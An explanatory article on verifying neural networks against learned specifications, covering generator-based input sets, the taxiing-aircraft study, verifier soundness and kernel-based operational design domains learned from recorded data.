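# Verifying neural networks against learned specifications

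## Proofs about neural networks and the specifications they need

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. A network that processes camera images may pass a million tests and still fail on the next image, whereas a proof covers every image in the set, including those nobody has collected. Such a proof needs a specification, which states which inputs can occur, how the surroundings respond to the network, and which outputs count as right. For many of the tasks that people give to neural networks, nobody knows how to write one down. Engineers have begun to supply the missing part with a second model trained on data, and the result is called a learned specification. The proof is as rigorous as before, but it holds only relative to a model that may be wrong. AI developers rely on a similar learned standard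 when they train language models against a reward model, a network fitted to human or AI judgements of which answers are good.

### What a verifier does

The network under verification, written f, is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. A verifier takes f together with a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of bad outputs, and tries to establish that

for every x: if x ∈ X, then f(x) ∉ Y.

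The verifier reports that the property holds, gives a counterexample (an input in X that f maps into Y), or reaches no verdict within the time limit. For most of its history, the field has used as examples the prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Their inputs are a few measurements, such as the distance and speed of an intruding aircraft. Their outputs are scores for possible turns, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a typical property: if the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and slow while the own aircraft is fast, the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. Every quantity here has a name and a unit, so an aviation expert can write the property by hand.

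A much smaller network can show how the proofs work. Most verifiers work best on networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that leave a positive value unchanged and turn a negative one into 0, so that relu(z) = max(0, z). The network f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x) has two such neurons. Let X be the interval from −1 to 1, and let Y contain all outputs of 1.5 or more. The property is true because f(x) is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1 on X, but a verifier has to prove it by reasoning about the neurons.

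Constraint solving turns the question into equations and inequalities and looks for a counterexample. Here the constraints are a = relu(x), b = relu(−x), y = a + b, −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the negation of the property, y ≥ 1.5. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, and fixing the state of each one leaves a linear problem, which standard algorithms handle well. If only the first neuron is active, y = x, which is at most 1. If only the second is active, y = −x, which is also at most 1. Both can be active, or both inactive, only at x = 0, where y = 0. No case allows y ≥ 1.5, so the property holds. But the number of cases can reach 2ⁿ for n neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time on bad instances. Its solver delays case splits until they are needed, and it was used to prove properties of the ACAS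 Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each.

Bound propagation passes whole intervals through the network instead of solving for single points. If x lies in [−1, 1], then relu(x) and relu(−x) each lie in [0, 1], and their sum y lies in [0, 2]. This bound is correct but too loose to rule out y = 1.5, because the interval calculation ignores that both neurons share one input and cannot both reach 1. Albarghouthi's smallest example of this problem is a network that computes x − x. For x between 0 and 1, intervals give a range of [−1, 1] for an output that is always 0. The usual remedy is branch and bound, which splits the problem and bounds each piece. On [−1, 0] the first neuron is 0, and on [0, 1] the second is 0, so y lies in [0, 1] in both halves and cannot be 1.5. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes how practical tools attach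 the specification to the network as a final neuron, here 1.5 − y, and compute a lower bound on its value. Before the split that bound is −0.5, which is inconclusive. After the split it is 0.5 in each half, which proves that y is always below 1.5.

Tools of this second kind, running on graphics processors, now lead the field. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and the rest with a counterexample. One of the networks had 138 million parameters. Many of these problems concern very small sets of inputs, so the results do not show that large networks are easy to verify in general. Still, much of the difficulty now lies in stating the property to be proved. Albarghouthi is among those who think specification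 is harder than verification.

### Properties that nobody can write in pixels

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives the example of a car with a neural network that takes the image from the front camera and outputs a command such as "accelerate" or "decelerate". The car is required to slow down as soon as a stop sign comes into view. To verify this, someone would have to define the set of all pixel arrays that show a stop sign, at any position, size and angle, in any light. Anyone who could write that definition would already have a stop-sign detector and would not need machine learning. The difficulty is general, because people use deep learning for tasks they cannot define.

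Like the required output, the set of inputs X can be hard to specify. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a wing camera, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The safety requirement is simple in terms of the aircraft's state, which is two numbers, its distance from the centre line and its heading error. But the network's input is 128 numbers, and X would have to contain every 128-pixel array that looks like this runway.

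For years researchers mostly worked on a property that avoids both problems. They take one image c, let X be all images in which no pixel differs from c by more than, say, 0.1, and require that the network give the same answer for every image in X. This property, called robustness, needs no definition of a stop sign or a runway. But it leaves out skid marks on the runway and changes in lighting, as Katz and colleagues point out in the taxiing study, and a robustness proof around c doesn't cover images that are far from c.

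Xie and colleagues propose training a second network, g, to detect stop signs and using it to state the requirement that whenever g(x) is "yes", f(x) must be "decelerate". They call g a specification network. The requirement is now a constraint on the inputs and outputs of two networks, which existing verifiers can process.

### Four places where a learned model can enter

A specification has several parts, and a learned model can supply any of them.

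*The set of inputs.* For the taxiing aircraft, Katz and colleagues trained a generator, a network that turns the aircraft's state and two latent variables into a realistic camera image. The latent variables are free inputs that represent whatever varies in the image when the state does not. Feeding the generator's output into f gives a combined network with only four inputs, each with simple bounds. The guarantee is that the aircraft stays on the runway if the generator can produce every image that the camera will deliver. In safeNLP, a text benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the allowed inputs are a box around many reworded versions of a sentence. A language model writes some of the rewordings, and another trained network converts them all into the numbers that define the box.

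*The domain of operation.* Engineers call the conditions under which a system should work safely its operational design domain. They describe it by conditions such as speed, weather and traffic density, not single sensor readings. They can write it by hand or fit a boundary around data recorded in service. With a fitted boundary, the proof's guarantee holds if the boundary encloses the conditions the system will meet.

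The specification network g takes the place of a definition in the property itself. If g outputs "yes" on every image that shows a stop sign, then f brakes for every stop sign.

*The model of perception or environment.* A controller works in a closed loop in which perception drives control, control changes the vehicle's state, and the new state changes what the camera sees. A proof about the loop needs a model of how the vehicle moves. It may also use a perception abstraction, a simple model that replaces the camera and vision network by listing the outputs they may give in each state. Both models can come from data. The proof then guarantees that the loop is safe if the real vehicle and vision network never do anything the models exclude.

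All of these guarantees are conditional on the learned part of the specification being right. Let X be the set of real inputs and Y the set of actually bad outputs, and let X̂ and Ŷ be their learned versions. The verifier proves that x ∈ X̂ implies f(x) ∉ Ŷ. This guarantees that f is safe on real inputs if X is contained in X̂ and Y in Ŷ. Any real input x then lies in X̂, so f(x) is outside Ŷ and therefore outside Y. Where the right output depends on the input, as with stop signs, Y becomes a set of forbidden input-output pairs, and the same argument applies. The proof assumes both containments, which are claims about the world, so a successful run is no evidence for them.

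### Which errors are safe

A safety proof for a model carries over to the real system if the model is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. In the two-neuron example, suppose that real inputs range over [−1, 1] and the learned set is [−1.2, 1.2]. A proof that outputs stay below 1.5 on the learned set also covers every real input. The proof may not carry over if the model is an under-approximation, which leaves out some real behaviour. If the learned set is [−0.5, 0.5], a verifier can correctly prove that outputs never exceed 0.5 on that set, but the real input 1 still produces an output of 1.

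Under-approximations are better suited to finding faults, because a failure inside one is real, while a failure inside an over-approximation may involve something that never happens. The taxiing study over-approximates the aircraft's motion. Katz and colleagues divide the state space into cells and compute, for each cell, a set of next cells that includes all those the aircraft could reach and possibly some it could not. A cell is safe if the analysis finds no route off the runway from it. Finding a route is inconclusive, because the aircraft may be unable to follow it.

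Verifiers follow the same rule in their own calculations. The interval [0, 2] for the two-neuron network was loose, but it contained every true output. A method that guarantees this is called sound. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, instead estimates the range of outputs from sampling and optimisation, so its ranges may be too narrow. Its developer describes the resulting "holds" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

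The over-approximation X̂ has to contain every real input and yet fit the real inputs closely. The largest possible X̂ for a camera is the set of all pixel arrays, which contains every real image. But nearly all of these arrays are noise, and a network that works well on real roads will usually fail on some of them. The proof then fails, and the counterexamples are of little use because no camera would ever record them, a complaint that Xie and colleagues make about existing methods. Ordinary training does not guarantee either property. A generator learns to produce images that resemble its examples, and it will probably miss some real images and produce some that could not occur, which makes it neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation. The extra images can cause false alarms, but the missed images are more dangerous because the proof does not cover them. Katz and colleagues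 accordingly state their guarantee only for the images that their generator can produce.

### Learned proofs and learned specifications

Machine learning can also supply part of a proof, where its errors do much less harm because a verifier checks the result. To prove that a controlled system settles at a target state, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is lowest at the target and falls at every step. To prove that a system never becomes unsafe, they look for a barrier certificate, a function that marks out a region containing no unsafe states, which the system cannot leave once inside. These functions are hard to find by hand, so researchers now train neural networks to represent them. A trained network V is only a candidate, and a verifier then checks that V falls throughout a region of states. If training went badly and V rises at some state, a sound verifier either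 finds that state or fails to complete the proof, so it does not give a false guarantee.

LSNC-ReLU, another benchmark in the 2026 competition, contains both a learned proof object and a learned specification. Its designers trained a controller and a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor drone moving in two dimensions. They also trained a third network to approximate the physical equations of the drone's motion, so that the whole problem would consist of ReLUs. The Lyapunov network is the proof object, and an error in it makes the check fail. The motion network is the learned specification, because it helps define what it means for the Lyapunov function to fall at every step. If the motion network has an error, the check can still pass even though the result is false of the real drone.

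A mathematical proof that an AI system writes in Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics, is in the same category as the Lyapunov network, because a small trusted program, the kernel, checks each step whether a person or a language model wrote it. The kernel does not check whether the theorem is the right one to prove. A valid Lean proof about the images a generator produces does not establish the same result for images from the camera.

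Checking is less reliable in neural network verification than in Lean, because the verifiers are large programs with bugs of their own. *SoundnessBench* (2024) hid counterexamples in its test problems and found faults in three established tools, including α,β-CROWN. At the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for one leading tool, NeuralSAT, and one for α,β-CROWN. They recorded none for Vibecheck, the second-place tool, which two researchers had produced with the coding agent Claude Code in about two months. A counterexample is easy to confirm by running f on it. A verdict that a property holds is harder to confirm, unless the verifier also writes out a proof that a smaller program can check. The tools have not fully adopted this practice, and the organisers name a requirement of this kind as a longer-term goal.

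That fix isn't available for g, the stop-sign detector, because a formal check would need a formal definition of a stop sign. Engineers trained g because they had no such definition. They can measure its error rate on labelled photographs or compare it with another detector, but that detector would also need to be checked. This evidence may be strong, but it is statistical and depends on whether the photographs resemble what the car will encounter.

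## Generative models that stand for the inputs

A generator G, such as the one in the taxiing study, produces an image from a state s and latent variables z. The allowed images are all those that G can produce while s and z stay within stated ranges. This set has an exact mathematical definition, so a verifier can work with it. Researchers have worked more on computing proofs about such sets than on checking whether the sets contain the images a real camera will produce.

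### Joining a generator to the network

With the output of G connected to the input of f, the two form a single network, and the property to prove becomes

for every s ∈ S and z ∈ Z: f(G(s, z)) ∉ Y,

where S and Z are boxes that give each variable a lowest and a highest value. The verifier treats the layers of G as the first layers of a longer network, and it needs no new algorithm as long as it supports the kinds of layer that G contains. It now searches a handful of variables instead of all the pixels. A counterexample is a pair (s, z), and running G on that pair produces a picture of the failure.

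The gain arises because G restricts which pixel values can occur together. For example, suppose a camera has two pixels with values s + z and s − z, where s lies between −1 and 1 and z between −0.2 and 0.2, and f subtracts the second pixel from the first. Each pixel can lie anywhere from −1.2 to 1.2, so a specification that lets the pixels vary independently allows outputs from −2.4 to 2.4. When f is joined to the generator, it outputs (s + z) − (s − z) = 2z, which lies between −0.4 and 0.4.

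A verifier keeps this gain only if it tracks how both pixels depend on s and z. Plain intervals don't track this, just as they didn't track the link between the two neurons in the earlier example. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of bound on a simulated cart that balances a pole using camera images. Within the same time limit, plain intervals settled none of the starting states, while bounds that are linear functions of the inputs settled about 73%.

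In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) connected generators to classifiers of handwritten digits, but they only estimated how often the classifiers were correct, by sampling random latent values. Ten thousand samples give that rate to within about one percentage point but can miss rare failures.

In *Generate and Verify*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) studied a network f that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker, using black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels from a driving simulator. Their generative model G produces such an image from the car's distance and angle. They divided the combinations of distance and angle into 400 cells and used a solver to try to prove, for each cell, that the estimate is always within 25 centimetres of the true distance. The solver proved this for 55% of the cells, found counterexamples in 14% and was inconclusive on the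 rest. The run took 208 hours.

Many generators draw their latent variables from a normal distribution, which is unbounded, but verifiers need bounds. In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (2021), Toledo, Shriver and colleagues therefore restrict each latent variable to the range from −c to c standard deviations. They give c = 5 as a choice, which covers 99.99994% of the distribution of a single latent variable. For d independent variables, the ranges form a box that covers that fraction raised to the power d. These figures describe how much of the generator's output is covered, and they don't measure how many real images the generator can produce. Toledo and colleagues note that a proof method that over-approximates also needs an over-approximating model of the inputs. Their box meets that requirement for the latent values, but nothing ensures that the generated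 images meet it.

Toledo and colleagues tested the method with seven existing tools and 93 generators on two networks, one for pictures of clothing and one that steers a drone. The method most clearly helped in finding faults, because the counterexamples looked much more like real data than those the tools found without a generator. The tools could also prove some properties, but scale remained a problem.

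### The taxiing study

Katz and colleagues extended the method from single images to a closed loop. They collected 10,000 images in a flight simulator along a 200-metre stretch of one runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centreline and pointed up to 30 degrees away from it. The state consists of the offset p and the heading error θ. The two latent variables mainly represent the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

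Katz and colleagues trained the generator as a generative adversarial network (GAN). A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. The best generators of this type used convolutional layers, which most verifiers at the time could not process. The researchers therefore trained a smaller network, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, to reproduce the convolutional generator's images. This step, called distillation, adds another source of error because the proof covers the smaller network's images rather than the original generator's.

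The controller f estimates p and θ from the image, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering angle φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. The aircraft then moves according to

p′ = p + vΔt sin θ and θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ,

where v is the speed of 5 metres per second, L is the 5 metres between the front and back wheels, and Δt is the time step. The researchers used 128 by 128 cells, 16,384 in all, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell the verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all latent values. Sine and tangent both increase over the relevant range, so putting the extreme values into the equations gives a rectangle that contains every possible next state. Every cell that overlaps this rectangle counts as a possible successor.

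Katz and colleagues used this map of successors to check two properties. The first is that the aircraft stays on the runway, which extends 10 metres to each side of the centreline. They marked all cells beyond the edges as failures, then repeatedly marked any cell with a marked successor until there were no more to mark. No route leads off the runway from the remaining cells, which include every position on it as long as the heading error is fairly small. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft near the edges and pointing away from the centreline, which probably have no time to turn.

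The second property is that the aircraft approaches the centreline. The researchers took all positions on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees and computed which cells the aircraft could reach from them over time. The set of reachable cells shrank to a small region around the centreline and stopped changing after 16 seconds, so the aircraft stays in that region at all later times.

The calculation lets the latent variables take new values at every step, so a centreline dash could appear and vanish as it never would on a real runway. This error is safe because it only adds behaviour. Other safe errors in the calculation turned out to be large. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, joined G and f to the motion equations and analysed two control steps at once instead of one. Their final region had 240 cells, compared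 with 661 when they ran the earlier method themselves. Their run of the earlier method converged after 22 seconds instead of the published 16, which suggests that the published time depends on details of the implementation. These refinements tighten the proof but do not change its dependence on the generator.

### What the generator leaves out

Katz and colleagues originally let both latent variables range from −1 to 1. Their first verification results led them to images with visible artefacts at the edges of that range, so they cut it to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the latent square. The cut was reasonable because no camera records such artefacts. Generators often produce some unusable images. When Fijalkow and Gupta showed five people 100 generated digits, 4 were unrecognisable or misread. But shrinking the set of inputs can only make a property easier to prove, and Katz and colleagues did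 so after seeing verification results. Their safeguard against also removing real images was a separate measurement, which hardly changed.

Katz and colleagues measured recall, the fraction of training images that have a generated image within a chosen distance. For each training image, they computed the closest image that the generator can produce. Distance here is the Euclidean distance between the two images' lists of pixel values. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. In the worst match for the generator they used, the edge line of the runway was at a slightly wrong angle.

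Recall measures how well the generator reproduces the images it was trained on, so it may be higher than it would be on new ones. Using recall to bound the probability of meeting an uncovered image would require measuring it on images not used in training. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of which differences matter to f, because a large change in the grass may not affect f's output, while a small change in the centreline may affect it strongly. All the images came from one simulator and one stretch of runway, and the researchers leave other weather and times of day to future work.

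The proof also does not cover a training image that is merely close to a generated one. The verifier did not check that image, and neural networks can change their output sharply after small changes to the input. One remedy would be to verify all images of the form G(s, z) + d, where d is any change of pixels no larger than r. If every real image lies within r of a generated one, this larger set contains every real image, as the guarantee requires. However, d has 128 components, so the verifier again has to handle all the pixels, though only over a small range. Katz and colleagues list combining latent variables with pixel noise as future work.

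The most serious error they found was mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few of the kinds of image in its training data. Besides training the small generator to copy the large generator's images, as described above, they had tried training it directly against the discriminator. The resulting generator produced only views from between the dashes of the centreline. Such images can fool a discriminator because each one looks real.

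A collapsed generator makes the proof easier. As an invented example, suppose that the aircraft is 2 metres to the right of the centreline and parallel to it, and that f estimates the offset as 1.8 to 2.2 metres when no dash is in view but can go as low as −1 when there is one. Without dashes, the steering command lies between −1.6 and −1.3, which steers the aircraft towards the centreline. With dashes, it can reach +0.74, which steers the aircraft away. A verifier that uses the collapsed generator does not cover the case with dashes, so it computes a narrower range of commands, finds fewer successor cells and proves more states safe. Anyone who chose between generators by the number of states they could prove safe would tend to pick the collapsed one.

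Recall did expose the problem here, because the training images furthest from the collapsed generator's output had centreline dashes it could not draw. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which also uses generative models as specifications, points out that a failed proof may reveal inputs where the generator needs more training. Such a failure gives engineers an image to inspect, as the artefacts did in the taxiing study. Images missing from the generator's output leave them nothing to inspect, so the gap is harder to notice unless someone measures it.

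Training data can make the omission worse. Serrano and colleagues trained f and G on images from the same collection. If such a collection contains no wet roads, f has never learned to handle them and G cannot generate them, so the proof does not cover the inputs on which f is most likely to fail.

Fijalkow and Gupta tested how much the choice of generator matters. They trained two generators in the same way on separate halves of a large digit collection, and each classifier scored roughly the same on images from either one. This is evidence that it matters little which images happened to be sampled for training, although two generators can also produce similar scores because both lack the same kinds of image. The kinds of image in the collection matter more. One small classifier scored 98.9% on images from a generator trained on standard digits, and 92.8% on images from a generator also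 trained on rotated, sheared and shifted versions.

### The price of a realistic generator

Solvers usually prove less when the generator produces more varied inputs. Serrano and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the lane marker could have a gap of varying width, represented by one latent variable. The solver proved 37% of the cells, compared with 55% in the first experiment, even though the researchers doubled the permitted error to 50 centimetres. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second experiment also used a different f and a different range of states.

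In work on faces and objects, researchers usually check whether a classifier gives the same answer while one thing about a picture changes, such as the direction a person is facing. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, define such a change with a generator and an encoder, a second network that finds latent values for a given photograph. They encode two photographs, draw a straight line between the two sets of latent values, and include in the specification every image the generator produces from points on that line. In pixel space, though, these images form a complicated curve that is hard to bound.

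Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, report that this earlier line of work proved 23.8% of its queries for a medium-sized network. (LVM stands for latent variable model, a trained pair of encoder and generator.) They tested generators of three sizes in front of a classifier that labels faces as male or female. For each query, the verifier tried to prove that the label stays the same between two views of a face. It proved 61 and 64 of 100 queries with the two smaller generators. The largest generator produced the images closest to the real photographs on a standard measure of image quality, but with it the verifier proved no queries and left 58 undecided.

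Their own method removes the generator from the calculation. They split f into its early layers, which extract features from the image, and its final layers, which decide on the label. An invertible network then connects the features to the latent variables. To check a set of latent values, the verifier runs them backwards through the invertible network to obtain features, then forwards through the final layers to obtain labels, so it never has to process an image. On the same task, the method proved between 88 and 99 of 100 queries, depending on where f was split, and averaged less than three seconds per query. It also worked on pictures of traffic signs with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier much larger than the taxiing controller.

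Hanspal and Lomuscio note that if a generator cannot draw some variation, such as glasses, the verifier may wrongly report that glasses do not affect f. Their method avoids this problem because the verifier works on features of f itself, so a poor drawing does not affect the result. But they do not claim to have solved the problem of coverage. A real photograph of a head turned halfway may have latent values that lie off the line between the two end views. They measured the distance from this line for objects in intermediate positions and found that it was mostly small but not zero. Turning latent values back into pictures is also unreliable. For the faces, only 34% of the counterexamples still changed the classifier's output once the generator had drawn them, though a short search nearby then found a genuine one every time. A latent variable may also control more than its label suggests.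 *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) gives the example of a variable meant to change the gender of a face, which should not also change hair colour.

Geng and colleagues instead removed the latent variables, so that each state produces exactly one image. They argue that latent variables have no physical meaning, which forces engineers to give them wide ranges and makes the verifier cover images that the camera never records. For the cart and pole, removing them reduced the width of the computed range for the safety margin from 0.96 to about 0.015. Using one image per state is reasonable in their simulations, where the state largely determines the image. On a road, a car at the same distance looks different in sunshine and in rain, and such a generator leaves out all but one version. This omission affects the proof in the same way as mode collapse,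 although here it is a deliberate design choice. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their generator may perform poorly with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

They also trained the generator partly on f, the controller under verification, so that it learns both to copy the pixels and to produce images on which f chooses the same action as on the real image. This addresses the weakness of pixel distance, since the camera affects the loop only through f's action. In a simulation of a car driving up a hill, this training cut the average gap between the generated and real trajectories from about 3% of the state range to 0.07%. But it also fits the generator to one particular f, as the researchers observed when they weighted this part of the training very heavily, so a new version of f may need a new generator. The measured gaps are also averages over 20 starting states, while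 the guarantee needs a limit on the worst case.

### Rendered scenes and the scale reached so far

Cai and colleagues applied their tighter analysis to a simulated emergency braking system. The images contain 24 times as many values as those in the taxiing study, and one version of the system uses transformer layers, the type used in language models. For a version with convolutional layers, 3,463 of 10,000 cells were unsafe in simulation. Analysing one step at a time proved none of the other cells safe, while analysing three steps at once proved 2,669 safe and left 3,868 undecided. With the transformer version, 5,707 cells were safe and about 8% were undecided. However, the four latent variables ranged only over ±0.01, and the researchers say current tools cannot yet handle wider ranges or more variables.

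Recent work replaces the generator with a three-dimensional model of a place. A Gaussian splat scene represents the place as many coloured, partly transparent blobs, which a program fits to photographs. To draw an image, the program projects the blobs onto the camera's image plane and blends them according to their distance. In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) compute lower and upper limits for each pixel's colour over a range of camera positions and angles. They prove that these limits contain every image the scene can produce in that range. Their largest images have 200 by 200 pixels, and their scenes contain more than 750,000 blobs.

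The limits are still loose. In a model of an airport, when the camera could move by up to half a unit, the upper and lower limits on a pixel's colour were 0.64 apart on average, on a scale where 1.73 means that the pixel could have any colour. When the same camera positions were sampled at random, the colours varied by an average of 0.07. Limits this loose could cause many false alarms.

A splat scene has an advantage over a GAN because its inputs are physical quantities, such as the camera's position. But the fitted scene is still a learned specification and has the same limits. For example, if the photographs used to fit it all show a dry runway, the scene contains no puddles.

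When a scene is simple enough, engineers can model its geometry directly instead of training a generator. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) computes the possible images of simulated control tasks by moving and layering the objects in them. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) uses the known shape of a target to guarantee a limit on the error in the camera's estimated position. Its assumption that nothing else is in view is restrictive, but an engineer can read and check it, which nobody can do with a generator's weights.

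The closed-loop proofs of Geng and colleagues use grey images of 96 by 96 pixels, about 72 times the number of pixels in the taxiing study. Their generator and controller together have fewer than 70,000 parameters. Verifiers can handle networks with millions of parameters when the set of inputs is small, according to *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026). Following a wide range of images through the loop step after step is harder. Geng and colleagues traced most of the looseness in their results to the generator and controller, and less to the equations of motion. For a braking system with four state variables, their best method left 56% of the starting states undecided.

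These generators are also far simpler than the diffusion models behind many realistic AI images. A diffusion model runs a large network many times to make one picture, and a verifier would have to carry its bounds through every run. Geng and colleagues leave even the step from their generated loop to the real system for future work.

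## Operating domains learned from recorded data

The proof in the taxiing study does not cover the controller at other airports or in snow. Before a system goes into service, engineers must define its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it may run. Experts usually write it as ranges for quantities such as wind speed and visibility. But these quantities affect one another in ways that are hard to write down, so some engineers now fit the domain to recorded data instead.

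### What the domain does in a safety argument

A safety claim about such a system has the form "if the conditions lie in the domain D, the system is safe". Before operation, engineers use D to decide which data to collect and which conditions to test or verify. During operation, a monitor compares the current conditions with D. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule that a car's self-driving system should engage only inside its domain and start a safe fallback when it meets conditions outside it.

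The monitor gives engineers some control over the assumption that real inputs lie in the specified set. Engineers cannot restrict a camera to the images that a generator can produce, but an operator can switch the system off whenever conditions leave D. This works as long as the system measures the relevant conditions and compares them with D correctly.

A learned domain can wrongly include or exclude conditions. A false exclusion leaves out a condition that belongs to the intended domain. Without a monitor, it creates a gap in the proof, just as a missing image does. With a monitor, it makes the system stop when it could have continued. This is often only a nuisance, but Ünal and colleagues point out that an unnecessary fallback in dense traffic can be hazardous.

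If the learned domain D wrongly includes a condition, the system is allowed to run in a condition it was not designed for. A proof over all of D still covers that condition, but it shows only that the network f satisfies the stated property there. For example, if D wrongly includes icy roads, f may correctly command the car to brake and the car may still slide. Where engineers rely on tests, they may have run none in the wrongly included region.

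### How experts write a domain

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) defines an operating domain for a system that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Six parameters describe the aircraft's position and orientation, including the distance to the aiming point on the runway (0.08 to 3 nautical miles) and the roll angle (−10 to 10 degrees). The domain also includes conditions that simplify the task, such as a fully visible runway with standard markings. Weather, terrain and obstacles would also belong in the description, and Cappi and colleagues remark that such a list "could be infinite".

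The network receives images, so experts also have to translate these conditions into properties of images. Mist, for instance, becomes a range of contrast and brightness. Before this translation, Cappi and colleagues can at best define the network's domain as the infinite set of all images that a camera could record during landings on a very large set of runways. They call this definition unexploitable.

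Even when experts know every parameter and its range, they may not know which combinations can occur. The ranges define a box that contains every combination of values. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a flight domain in which, during take-off, the speed ranges from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and the altitude from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. This box includes an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet, which is impossible because no runway is that high.

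An expert can cut off that corner because the reason is obvious. Other limits, such as how landing speed depends on weather and visibility, are harder to state. Ten parameters have 45 pairs and 120 triples, any of which may have its own limit. Shapes with flat sides can remove corners from a box but cannot follow a curved boundary exactly.

### A kernel around every record

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from the records instead. Their method, developed at the German Aerospace Center, places a kernel around each recorded condition. A kernel is a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. For a single parameter, the kernel around record xᵢ is

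αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²)),

where σᵢ sets its width. The method combines the N kernels into one number, the affinity:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

A condition x belongs to the learned domain if its affinity α(x) is at least some threshold ζ. One nearby record is enough to make the affinity high, and several records at a moderate distance can also do so together.

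Suppose an aircraft has made two recorded landings, in crosswinds of 10 and 12 knots, and both kernels have a width of 1 knot.

- At 11 knots, each kernel gives exp(−0.5) = 0.607, so the affinity is 1 − 0.393 × 0.393 = 0.845.
- At 13 knots, the nearer kernel gives 0.607 and the other exp(−4.5) = 0.011, so the affinity is 1 − 0.393 × 0.989 = 0.611.
- At 15 knots, the nearer kernel gives 0.011 and the other almost nothing, so the affinity is 0.011.

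With a threshold of 0.6, the domain includes 11 and 13 knots but not 15. With several parameters, the distance depends on all of them, so a combination far from every record gets a low affinity even if each value is normal on its own. The method can therefore capture unstated interactions between parameters.

Engineers may also have records known to lie outside the domain. Suppose that 13 knots is one of these, and that they allow such points an affinity of at most 0.2. The method finds the kernel that contributes most at 13 knots, the one at 12, and multiplies its σ² by a fixed factor, here one half. The affinity at 13 knots falls to 0.375, still too high, and a second halving brings it to 0.145. Christensen and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends with every known outside point below the limit. However, the two halvings also lower the affinity at 11 knots, from 0.845 to 0.660.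 In their tests on artificial domains, at most 5% of the valid points that had been inside the learned domain fell outside it after such adjustments.

Repeated records cause a different problem. If the aircraft had landed 100 times in a crosswind of 12 knots, the original kernels would give an affinity of 0.67 at 15 knots, although the extra landings contain no information about stronger winds. The method therefore merges records that the instruments could not distinguish. It also sets the kernel widths from the data. Let d be the median distance from a record to its nearest neighbour. Records with close neighbours get widths of nearly d√(ln N), and isolated records get much narrower ones, so a single unusual record adds little to the domain.

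Christensen and colleagues prove that, with these widths, the learned domain approaches the true one in volume as the number of records grows. The proof assumes that the records are independent and spread uniformly over the true domain, but records from real operation usually cluster around routine conditions. With a limited number of records, accuracy also depends on how the parameters interact, because each kernel stretches only along the parameter axes. The researchers tested this on narrow bands with 1,000 records, measuring overlap as the area shared by the learned and true domains divided by the area of their union. The overlap was 0.916 for a band parallel to an axis and 0.744 for a steep diagonal band, in which the two parameters constrain each other closely.

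### What the calibrated threshold guarantees

Christensen and colleagues choose the threshold ζ by conformal calibration on valid records kept out of the construction. For example, with 99 such records and an accepted false-exclusion rate of 10%, engineers compute each record's affinity and set ζ to the tenth-lowest value. A new valid record from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls below ζ is at most 10%. In repeated tests on artificial domains, the measured false-exclusion rates for this target were between 9.85% and 10.35%.

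The guarantee limits false exclusions but not false inclusions. A domain that includes every possible condition never excludes a valid one, so it meets any target for false exclusions. Calibration uses only valid records, which contain no information about how many invalid conditions the domain includes.

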